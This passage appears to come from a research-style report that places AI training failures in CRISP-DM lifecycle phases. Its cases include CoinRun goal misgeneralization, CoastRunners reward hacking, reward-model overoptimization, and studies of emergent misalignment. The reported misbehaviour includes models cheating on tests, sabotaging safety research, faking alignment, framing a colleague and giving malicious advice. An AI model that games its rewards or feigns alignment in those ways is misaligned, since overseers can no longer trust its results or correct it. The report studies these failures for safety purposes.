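Testing several repairs, alone and together, takes much less computing power with a small agent in a simulated world than with a large language model. A training run in the best-known study of goal misgeneralization took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. In a simulation, researchers can also calculate how well an agent met their real aim, which companies can seldom do as exactly. If researchers can't place a failure in one of CRISP-DM's six phases under these conditions, they are unlikely to be able to do so in a much larger system. The main experiments date from 2016 to 2022, and later work has confirmed some of their results and qualified others.

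### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to a random place within reach, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

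An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, against 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A tester who saw the 59 percent without the baseline could easily conclude that the agent had half learned the right goal.

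Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of levels. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of them greatly reduced the failure, and a larger share reduced it further. In a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, a little variety was not enough. They placed the cheese at random within a region near the top right corner, and the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

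One obvious place to locate the CoinRun failure is data preparation. A program generated the levels, which corresponds to CRISP-DM's task of constructing new records, and changing only the levels removed most of the problem. The failure could also be located in evaluation. Under the usual split that Chapman and colleagues recommend, the coin would have been at the far right in both the training and test levels, so an agent that simply ran right would have passed. The evaluation phase also allows the team to try the model in the real application "if time and budget constraints permit", and a trial with moved coins would have exposed the problem.

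Which of the two phases is at fault depends on what counts as the failure. If it is the agent running past coins, the training levels caused it, and a better test would not have changed what the agent had learned. If it is a team approving this agent for levels where the coin moves, either a better test or better training levels would have prevented it. A project manager would probably mean the second. If the coin stays at the far right in use, neither phase was flawed, just as the bank's dataset was harmless until the bank bought a competitor.

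Modeling also contributed, because the training levels were consistent with two goals and something in the training method favored one of them. The method trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable and found that the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. The critic predicted the most reward just before the wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on its predictions. The actor and the critic were trained on the same levels with the same reward but learned different substitutes for the coin.

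Developers can therefore attempt a repair in the modeling phase. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the highest average reward with training for the lowest worst-case regret, where regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible behavior. Suppose the coin is elsewhere in 2 percent of levels. An agent that misses every one of those coins loses only 2 percent of the average reward, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum could fail to correct it. Its regret on those levels, however, is the full 10 points. In the paper's experiments, standard training on randomly varied levels still produced goal misgeneralization, while regret-based methods were more robust but did not find the ideal policy in every case. The encouraging result at 2 percent therefore looks less dependable as a general rule.

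*CoinRun* also describes a repair that uses the new levels. An agent kept learning on levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward there, and went back for a coin where the standard agent stayed stuck.

### Monster Gridworld

In CoinRun the training levels never distinguished the two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where the training data did contain the necessary information. An agent moves around a grid, earning a point for each apple and losing one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing, but if a monster collides with an agent carrying a shield, both the monster and the shield are destroyed. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

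Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so "prefer shields" worked nearly as well as "prefer shields while there are monsters". In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

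A CRISP-DM team would record the episode length as a parameter setting, which is an output of modeling. But the setting left a kind of situation out of the training data, which sounds like a fault in data preparation. The ambiguity matters little here, because a team following either label would find the same number in the same configuration file.

The order of the phases is a bigger problem. The data quality check assumes that the data exist before anyone builds a model, but here, as usual in reinforcement learning, the agent generated its own data. Situations without monsters became common only after the agent had learned to destroy them, so a team could not have noticed the gap by inspecting the data beforehand. The team could easily have caught the failure by testing the agent for as long as they planned to use it.

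Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples offer little evidence of how often such failures happen by accident. In one unplanned case, an agent that had learned a route by following an expert partner kept following when the researchers substituted a partner that took the wrong route, even though the agent could observe the penalties it was receiving.

### CoastRunners

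The standard example of reward hacking is a boat race described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people take the aim of the game, CoastRunners, to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

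The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. They had also included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. A benchmark that uses the same score as training cannot reveal this failure, because the circling boat scores extremely well.

In CRISP-DM, the fault belongs to the business understanding phase, when the guide asks teams to write down their assumptions, including implicit ones. The team could have listed the assumption that a high score means a finished race, then tested it by calculating by hand how many points a boat could earn by circling. But that requires someone to think of circling, and it is much easier to watch one race during evaluation and see that the boat never finishes.

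Google DeepMind (2020) gives a slightly different diagnosis, treating the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward given on the way to a goal to make the goal easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behavior is best unless they are potential-based. Roughly, a potential-based reward gives the boat points for moving forward along the course and takes away the same number for moving back, so a full circle adds nothing. On this account, the developers' aim was clear and the fault lies in how they trained the agent for it, which is a modeling choice. OpenAI's own account better supports placing the fault in business understanding, because its researchers had adopted the game's score as a measure of success rather than adding it as an aid to learning.

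Besides more careful reward design, OpenAI suggested training on human demonstrations, adding a small amount of human feedback, or training on many similar games to learn the usual goal of a race. The last three would change the data or the training method and could leave the game's scoring as it is.

### Larger models with the same flawed reward

A flawed reward can also be harmless until the agent reaches a certain size. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on each flawed reward and measured the true reward separately. For five of the nine, the true reward fell as the agents grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a size where the agent switched to a different strategy.

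The paper's clearest example is a car trying to join a busy highway. The true aim was to keep commutes short, but the agent's reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller models let the car merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp, which can keep the average higher. For example, if ten cars traveling at 20 meters per second slow to 16 when an eleventh joins them at 12, the average speed is 15.6. If the eleventh car stays stopped on the ramp, its passengers never get to work, but the average is 18.2.

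An investigator could reasonably place this failure in business understanding, where someone replaced commute time with speed. But the same reward had worked acceptably with a smaller model. If a company had used the small model for a year and then upgraded, the only recorded change would be the number of parameters, which belongs to modeling. Undoing the upgrade would restore the traffic. Correcting the reward presumably would too, but Pan and colleagues trained their agents only on the flawed rewards and did not show what large models do with the true one. Without those runs, the interaction between reward and model size is very plausible but has not been measured.

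CRISP-DM's procedure could lead a team toward the failure. In the modeling phase, the analysts rank their models and adjust the settings until they believe they have found the best one. Under the guide, they consider the business objectives as far as possible but rank the models mainly on technical criteria. If the criterion is average speed, the model that strands the car ranks first. The team could discover this problem only in the evaluation phase, by looking at commute times.

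Pan and colleagues also looked for warning signs. The correlation between the flawed reward and the true one was negative in the highway example, so checking it would have helped there, but it was positive in the other cases they tested. They also built detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a smaller model that people had already approved. Every detector they report scored below 60 percent on at least one task, on a scale where guessing gives 50.

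Not every flawed reward did harm, and the effect depended on which kind of capability the researchers increased. For a Riverraid reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, Pan and colleagues list no harm from larger models, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward. Whether the insulin case counts as a failure also depends on whose aim is used to judge it. The larger models reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues treat this as a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest care, though many doctors would call it a success. The business understanding phase is meant to settle whose aim to use.

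### Optimizing against a learned reward

In these examples people wrote the reward by hand. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied rewards that a model had learned from comparisons of answers. Because human judgments are expensive, the study used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models learned to predict its choices. Gao and colleagues then optimized a language model against a small reward model and scored its answers with the gold one. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's score kept rising.

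They optimized either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks its favorite. The gold score R followed a simple formula in each case:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-*n*

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here d is the distance from the starting model, defined as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly further optimization reduces it.

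For best-of-*n*, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and d is its square root. With 1,000 answers, the divergence is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so d = 2.43. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score is 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43) = 0.95. The score peaks at 1.00 when d = 2, which takes about 148 answers, and falls to 0.66 with 60,000 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using runs of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully at 60,000. In reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting value when d is about 2.72 times the value at which the score peaks, whatever α and β are.

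One test question was a riddle that asked what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, the reward model chose "A sponge". From 100, it chose a statement about tornadoes, which it scored much higher than the sponge but the gold model scored much lower. Single questions don't follow the curve neatly, though. From 30,000 answers, the reward model chose a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge.

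The decline could be due to a fault in the data phases, if the team collected too few comparisons, or in modeling, if it optimized too hard. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better scores and less decline, and that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. They also tested whether a poor reward model needed more training or more data. Going through the same comparisons four times did not help, but going once through four times as many helped substantially.

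Later work describes how the two phases depend on each other. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. If K is the smaller quantity, the team can gain by optimizing harder, and extra comparisons are of little use. If ln M is smaller, further optimization brings nothing or does damage, and the team needs more data. A formula like this would let a team decide where to make a repair without deciding which phase was to blame. It also shows how slowly data helps: raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only about 40 percent.

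In experiments over that range, the predicted dependence on M fit the results well. But for the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fit about equally well, so the square root is less certain than the general pattern. The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn directly from comparisons between answers. A lifecycle model with a separate stage for reward models would have no obvious place for that version of the failure.

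Unlike Pan, Gao and colleagues found that model size made little difference. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between the two reward scores was nearly the same. The study compared only two sizes, and answering questions may offer fewer radically different strategies than controlling traffic. Still, a team can't assume that a larger model will always exploit a flawed reward more.

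It is also unclear how much a team gains by penalizing distance from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' setup, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. Laidlaw (2025) reports in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* that a different way of keeping an agent close to a reference behavior worked better than existing methods.

### The cases on the CRISP-DM chart

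The table classifies each case by origin, detection and repair. "Joint origin" means the failure required choices in more than one phase. "Rival origin" means the phase of origin depends on how one describes the failure. "Possible detection" means a check could have revealed the problem if someone had already thought to look for it.

| Phase | CoinRun | Monster Gridworld | CoastRunners | Merging traffic | Learned reward |
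|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business understanding | | | Origin; possible detection; repair | Joint origin; possible detection; repair | |
| Data understanding | Possible detection | | | | Joint origin; repair by collecting more comparisons |
| Data preparation | Rival origin; repair | Rival origin | | | |
| Modeling | Possible repair | Rival origin; repair | Rival origin; possible repair | Joint origin; repair by using a smaller model | Joint origin; repair by stopping earlier |
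| Evaluation | Rival origin; detection | Detection | Detection | Detection | Detection |
| Deployment | Possible repair | | | | |

A careful CRISP-DM team would almost certainly have caught the boat's failure during evaluation, because the boat never finished a race. The team would probably have caught the stranded car in the same phase, provided that it evaluated the large model rather than relying on an earlier approval of the small one. The shield collector would have failed any test of realistic length.

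The learned reward is a harder case to judge, because the team would have needed fresh human judgments of the optimized model's answers, as in the control loop for a reward model. Even these judgments would have limits that the experiment leaves out. Real people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good, while the experiment's gold model was right by definition.

CoinRun is the case such a team would most likely have missed. CRISP-DM's data quality check has the same limit as the one in AMLAS. Somebody would have had to think of counting coin positions, and a video game has many features that never vary.

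These placements are also easier than real ones because the researchers usually knew the true aim exactly and built or selected cases with one main fault. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have a badly specified goal and also generalize it badly. An investigator would then face much the same problem as the team whose chatbot had two faults, because correcting only the reward would leave some of the bad behavior in place.

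## Experiments that vary training stages in language models

Researchers can also change one training stage of a language model, keep the later stages the same and measure the finished model. These experiments cost far more than training a CoinRun agent, so most use fairly small models and short training. But several of them, unlike the merging-traffic study, include results for both settings of two different choices, which are needed to measure an interaction.

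### Five paths through post-training

Suppose a developer applies SFT, then DPO, then RL, and notices a new behavior after the RL stage. RL may have produced the behavior, or may have brought out something the earlier stages left in the model. The developer can't tell which from a single training sequence, because each stage starts from the checkpoint the previous one produced. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, therefore trained the same pretrained models in five ways: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by RL, and SFT followed by both in either order. Their RL method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers each question several times and training favors the answers that score above the group's average.

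The researchers tracked how far a model leaned toward one group's opinions, because they could set exactly how one-sided the training data was. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, and reworded each training question in 25 ways. They then made eleven versions of the data, with the share of examples favoring the first group's answer rising from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. A political leaning is a mild failure, but it is still a failure if developers supply data that favors one group in 70 percent of examples and get a model that sides with that group 90 percent of the time.

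If n₁ of the model's answers match the first group's majority and n₂ match the second's, the agreement score is

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

The amplification score measures how much more one-sided the model is than its data. If p is the first group's share of the data, amplification is agreement − p when p is above 0.5, and p − agreement when p is below 0.5. In the example, the score is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

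The table averages the amplification scores for party, education and religion over the eight unbalanced mixtures from 10 to 90 percent. It covers questions whose meaning appeared in the training data. The highest possible average is 25 points.

| Path | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.3 | 15.9 | 16.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 17.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |
| SFT, GRPO | 11.7 | 2.1 | 12.8 |
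| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 3.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 17.2 | 8.7 | 12.8 |

Almost every path made the models more one-sided than their data. The exception was Qwen, which scored −5.7 on education questions after the path that ended with GRPO and then DPO. On questions the training data did not cover, the models leaned the same way but usually less strongly than the data.

Amplification averaged 4.4 points across the three models when GRPO came last and 12.9 when DPO came last. Liu and colleagues conclude that the order matters. However, only the last stage used unbalanced data, so swapping the methods also changed which one used that data.

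The two paths that end in GRPO allow a cleaner comparison because they use the same unbalanced GRPO data and differ only in whether a balanced round of DPO came first. The extra round reduced amplification for Llama and OLMo on all three topics, but increased it for Qwen on all three. The effect of the unbalanced data therefore depended on the earlier DPO stage, and the direction of this interaction depended on the pretrained model. Because the DPO data favored neither group, an investigator who inspected it would have found nothing wrong.

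The researchers suggest that DPO makes a model more confident. If all its sampled answers to a question are the same, none scores above the average, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. This could explain the results for Llama and OLMo, but not the increase for Qwen.

### Which later stages undo a preference

Liu and colleagues also tested whether later training could remove a political leaning. They fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama on the party questions, which produced models ranging from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. They then varied the data in the final stage of each training path.

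A second round of SFT overwrote the first. Whatever its starting point, the model reached equal agreement when between 40 and 60 percent of the new data was Democratic. The effects of DPO, by contrast, seemed roughly additive, with later training offsetting earlier training in the opposite direction. Balanced data left the model near its starting point, and an extreme model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach equal agreement.

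On the paths that included GRPO, some starting models could not be brought to equal agreement by any data mixture in the final stage. The effects of the stages were clearly not additive here, because data that could move a neutral model was not enough for some models that already had a leaning. The likely reason is that RL can strengthen only the answers a model sometimes gives.

Two models with the same final score could also respond differently to instructions. Among the two-stage models that were neutral at the end, those that had also been neutral after the first stage switched 58 percent of the relevant answers when instructed to choose the opposing group's answer. Those that had leaned Republican after the first stage switched only 7 percent, and those that had leaned Democratic only 5 percent. A survey of the finished models' opinions would not have revealed this difference, which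 only their training history explains.

A model's preference can come from another model's training. The researchers had models with known political leanings answer ordinary test questions, including school mathematics problems, and fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. The smaller models acquired the same leanings in every combination tested. A developer who searched the fine-tuning data for political opinions would find none.

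### Adding and removing text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tests whether a model's pretraining text still affects it after post-training. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied only the text about AI. The baseline used ordinary web text. For the filtered version, the team removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile nonhuman minds, about 9 percent of the pretraining text. For other versions, the team added synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well or badly. These made up about 1 percent of the text when the team added them throughout training.

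Every model then went through the same SFT and DPO. The test had 2,671 questions, each with two options, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model chooses whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text (baseline) | 44.7 | 34.9 |
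| Filtered | 30.9 | 30.8 |
| Bad behavior added throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Bad behavior added in mid-training only | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Bad behavior added at the very end | 73.5 | 45.7 |
| Good behavior added throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Good behavior added in mid-training only | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| Good behavior added at the very end | 0.9 | 15.2 |

Adding stories of bad behavior throughout training raised the rate of misaligned answers by 6.1 points before post-training. After post-training, the same model was 8 points better than the baseline. Using the formula from factorial trials, the interaction is

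26.9 − 34.9 − 50.8 + 44.7 = −14.1 points

Rescaling the outcome can remove some interactions, but not this one, because the effect changes direction. On 1,503 questions the team had written no documents for, the added text made almost no difference before post-training and lowered the rate by 10 points afterward. A developer who tested the models before post-training and kept only the best would have discarded one that was better than the baseline after post-training.

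Timing also mattered. When the team added the bad-behavior documents late, the models remained about 10 points worse than the baseline after post-training, even though they had trained on only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. One possible explanation is that early exposure gives a model a clearer representation of bad behavior, which post-training can suppress more easily. But the late versions differed from the early one in quantity as well as timing, and the team trained only one model of each kind, at about $35,000 each, so random variation could account for part of the difference. The researchers also can't explain why the model with these documents added throughout improved early in mid-training, when its share of them had not changed.

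Examples of good behavior were effective even when the team added them at the very end, though post-training weakened the effect. The post-training safety data mostly concerned misuse and toxic content, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking. The team thinks this mismatch is why post-training made the well-behaved models slightly worse.

The results also show that the most effective fix need not target the suspected cause. Removing text about AI, a suspected source of the misaligned answers, improved the finished model by only 4 points, while keeping that text and adding good examples at the end improved it by almost 20.

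### Mid-training and ambiguous demonstrations

Midtraining text can also influence what a model learns from later demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that identical fine-tuning could produce models with different values, depending on which synthetic documents the models had trained on beforehand. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how easily that influence disappears.

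The researchers invented a world in which the model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter with rules for sharing work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. During mid-training, a 110-billion-parameter model learned from 190 million tokens about dispatchers who followed one motive or the other. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 8,192 demonstrations in which both motives led to the same choice, much as "reach the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun. Finally, they tested it on cases where the motives conflicted.

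The model with charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the model with profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2 percent, with ones that favored profit, the model with charter documents followed the charter 13 percent of the time.

With ambiguous demonstrations, the choice of documents raised how often the model followed the charter from at most 8 percent to 90 percent, a difference of at least 82 points. When 2 percent of the demonstrations were profit-seeking, it could raise the rate by at most 13 points. The interaction between documents and demonstrations is therefore at least 69 points. As with the invented coding model, the apparent cause depends on the comparison. Undoing the 164 replacements suggests that fine-tuning is the cause, while comparing the two models after ambiguous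 fine-tuning suggests that mid-training is.

The model now followed the charter 13 percent of the time, but in conversation it described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Asking the model about its motives therefore did not reveal the change.

The post-training method also mattered. In a different, 26-billion-parameter model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over a control after SFT, but by 8 points after RL without written reasoning. Baines and colleagues ran most of their conditions only once, so the exact figures are less dependable than the large drop from 90 to 13 percent.

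### Reward hacking and how the task describes it

A model that learns one narrow kind of misbehavior can also begin to misbehave much more broadly, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reported a case that involved several stages. Researchers gave models information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents added during training, and then applied reinforcement learning to tasks where cheating earned a reward.

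The models learned to cheat and then misbehaved in unrelated situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned, among other things. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, the models still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the study with four open models. When synthetic documents were the only source of knowledge about the cheats, both Olmo models learned to cheat during RL, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the prompt also described the cheats, all four learned to cheat. An exploitable task and training on the documents were therefore not enough to make the GPT-OSS models cheat. The main comparisons always supplied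 knowledge of the cheats in some form, so they can't show how often a model would discover them by itself.

The broader misbehavior was inconsistent. One small Olmo model framed a colleague for misconduct in 65 percent of trials, but its average across all the tests was 12.8 percent. The largest GPT-OSS model's misalignment score fell with both documents and prompt hints. Golechha and colleagues also ran controls that used the same RL with the loopholes closed, and the small Olmo model became slightly more misaligned there too. Without these controls, they would have attributed too much of the problem to reward hacking.

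Jose and Stastny used a single open model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. Models that learned to cheat under the ordinary prompt became more misaligned. When the prompt called cheating acceptable, models cheated just as much but scored about the same on misalignment as models trained without loopholes. The effect of learning to cheat thus depended on how the prompt described cheating. Both causes occurred within the RL stage, so even a lifecycle model that listed SFT, DPO and RL separately would not separate them. The prompt's effect may also depend on the model, because Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from similar prompts.

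Jose and Stastny then tried giving the model the same message before RL. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model endorsed this view when asked, even when challenged. After RL, however, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its average misalignment score over ten measures ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents.

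Part of this difference may be additive, because the documents had already raised misalignment on one test before RL. Without that test, the starting difference is much smaller, but the models trained on the documents are still more misaligned after RL. This suggests an interaction, although a complete set of four rates would be stronger evidence.

Another experiment in the same paper is a better example of a failure that needs two stages. The researchers wrote about 19,000 documents linking reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that an action's results determine whether it is right. They compared the original model with three others: one trained on the documents, one that learned to reward hack through RL, and one that did both. Only the last gave substantially more consequentialist reasons for its answers to ethical questions.

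Consequentialism is a view people hold, not a failure in itself, but the result matters because no single training stage introduced the effect. Testing the model after training on the documents would have found little change, and so would testing the original model after RL. A developer could prevent the effect by removing either the documents or the reward hacking.

### Similar misalignment through SFT and RL

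Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced similar broad misalignment through SFT and RL. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance, and trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by RL with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. Both models then gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. After training on bad car advice, for instance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money. Such an answer shows that something went wrong in training, but not whether SFT or RL caused it.

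The researchers repeated both experiments on versions of the models without earlier safety training. Under SFT, this made little difference to the eventual misalignment, so there was no sign of an interaction. Under RL, these versions became substantially more misaligned. The researchers suspect that the starting model matters more in RL because it generates the answers that training then rewards. But the two experiments also used different models, so the training method may not explain all of the difference.

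Wang and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responds strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. It became more active in all the misaligned GPT-4o models they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate such characters and that narrow fine-tuning makes one of them more prominent. This is a plausible account of how the two stages together produce misalignment, but they didn't vary pretraining, so they didn't measure how much it contributes.

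The feature was useful for detection because its activity rose when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the ordinary test still found no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 percent of the health advice data or 75 percent of the code data was bad.

After fine-tuning on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, training on only 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1 percent. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5 percent, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. A lack of good medical advice in the original code training is very unlikely to have caused the misalignment, so the success of this repair is weak evidence of where the failure came from.

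### From small experiments to frontier models

Model size is one of several limits on these findings. Liu and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the amplification they found mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, as many current models routinely do. Jose and Stastny's standard RL run lasted only 24 steps, whereas a frontier developer may train for far longer on many kinds of task.

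A training stage may also appear powerful because its data closely resembles the test. *Alignment Pretraining* used thousands of synthetic documents about each scenario in its main test. More general stories about virtuous AI characters produced much smaller benefits.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is a more direct test. Its researchers used a model the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model. They trained one version on documents from *Alignment Pretraining* that described good behavior by AI systems, another on documents that described bad behavior, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, without safety training.

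On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In conversations, the model trained on documents about good behavior and the one trained on documents about bad behavior usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model with no added documents. In tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may help by making alignment more prominent to the model.

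The conversation results make it more believable that stories of bad behavior can leave a finished model better than the baseline. But they fit poorly with the finding that such stories do harm when added late, because OpenAI also added its documents after pretraining. The models, tests and post-training all differed between the two studies, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

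## Behaviour followed across saved checkpoints

A developer can often find out when a behavior appeared by running the same test on the checkpoint saved after each stage of training and seeing whether the behavior appears, grows or fades. This requires no further training, and it works on large models that went through their full training.

Each comparison measures a change between two neighboring checkpoints. If M₂ is a model after fine-tuning, M₃ is the same model after RL, and f is the rate of some behavior, the result is

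f(M₃) − f(M₂)

This is RL's effect on one particular starting model, so a single series of checkpoints can't measure an interaction between stages.

### Models with released checkpoints

Outsiders can use this method only if developers release the intermediate copies. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of the advice that models give, points out that closed vendors do not, so nobody outside can isolate what each post-training stage contributed. Most open releases leave them out too, according to Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a doctoral dissertation. Three families of models are exceptions:

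- *OLMo 2* and *OLMo 3*, from the Allen Institute for AI, come with checkpoints from before and during post-training. OLMo 3 has a Think version, which reasons in writing before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly.
- *Tülu 3*, the same institute's post-trained version of Llama 3.1, has checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RL, and its developers released all of the training data.
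- *K2-Horizon*, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, consists of six models with 380 checkpoints from every training stage.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used 25 pretraining and 12 mid-training checkpoints of one OLMo 2 model. *How2Everything* (2026) tested OLMo 2 models on writing how-to instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 10.4 to 22.3 during mid-training. A lifecycle model that merges mid-training with pretraining would not show that this increase happened during mid-training.

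Without a series of saved checkpoints, researchers can compare related models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found reward hacking in 0.4 to 0.8 percent of cases for DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training relied mainly on SFT, and in 12 to 16 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL. Neither model is an earlier version of the other, and they differ in all of their post-training, so the paper treats the result as an association between RL and hacking.

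### Command loops in K2-Horizon

The developers of K2-Horizon tracked their 375-billion-parameter model's behaviour on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks done in a live terminal session. Commands sometimes hang, and the model has to decide whether to wait or interrupt them. They trained the model with RL before SFT, the reverse of the usual order.

*K2-Horizon* counts an interrupt loop when the model tries to interrupt, exit or kill something in at least five turns in a row.

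| Measure | After mid-training | After RL | Released model, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials passed | 37.8% | 46.1% | 70.2% |
| Trials with an interrupt loop | 12.9% | 11.6% | Below 1% |
| Turns in loops that exactly repeat the previous commands | 61.8% | 0.3% | Not given |
| Waits, as a share of repeated commands | Under 5% | About half | Nearly all |
| Replies with an unreadable format, per trial | 1.49 | 3.26 | 0.11 |

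RL hardly changed how often the model got stuck in loops, but it almost stopped the model from repeating exactly the same commands. A team could therefore conclude either that RL had no effect on the fault or that RL fixed it, depending on which of the two it counted. RL also made the formatting worse even as the pass rate rose, probably because the RL tasks did not use this terminal program's format.

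The developers then searched the training data for an explanation. In the SFT demonstrations for this terminal program, the model waited in 70.1 percent of the turns that followed unchanged output. In comparable mid-training data, it waited in none of 446 such turns. This is good evidence that the demonstrations made waiting the standard response. They are a weaker explanation for why waiting had already become more common after RL, which included no examples from this program.

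It is also unclear whether SFT alone would have removed the loops, because SFT started from a model that had already stopped repeating itself word for word. The 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model went directly from mid-training to SFT, and its checkpoints are public. Counting its loops before and after SFT would be an easy check, although the difference in size would make the answer less certain.

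### The reward-hacking audit

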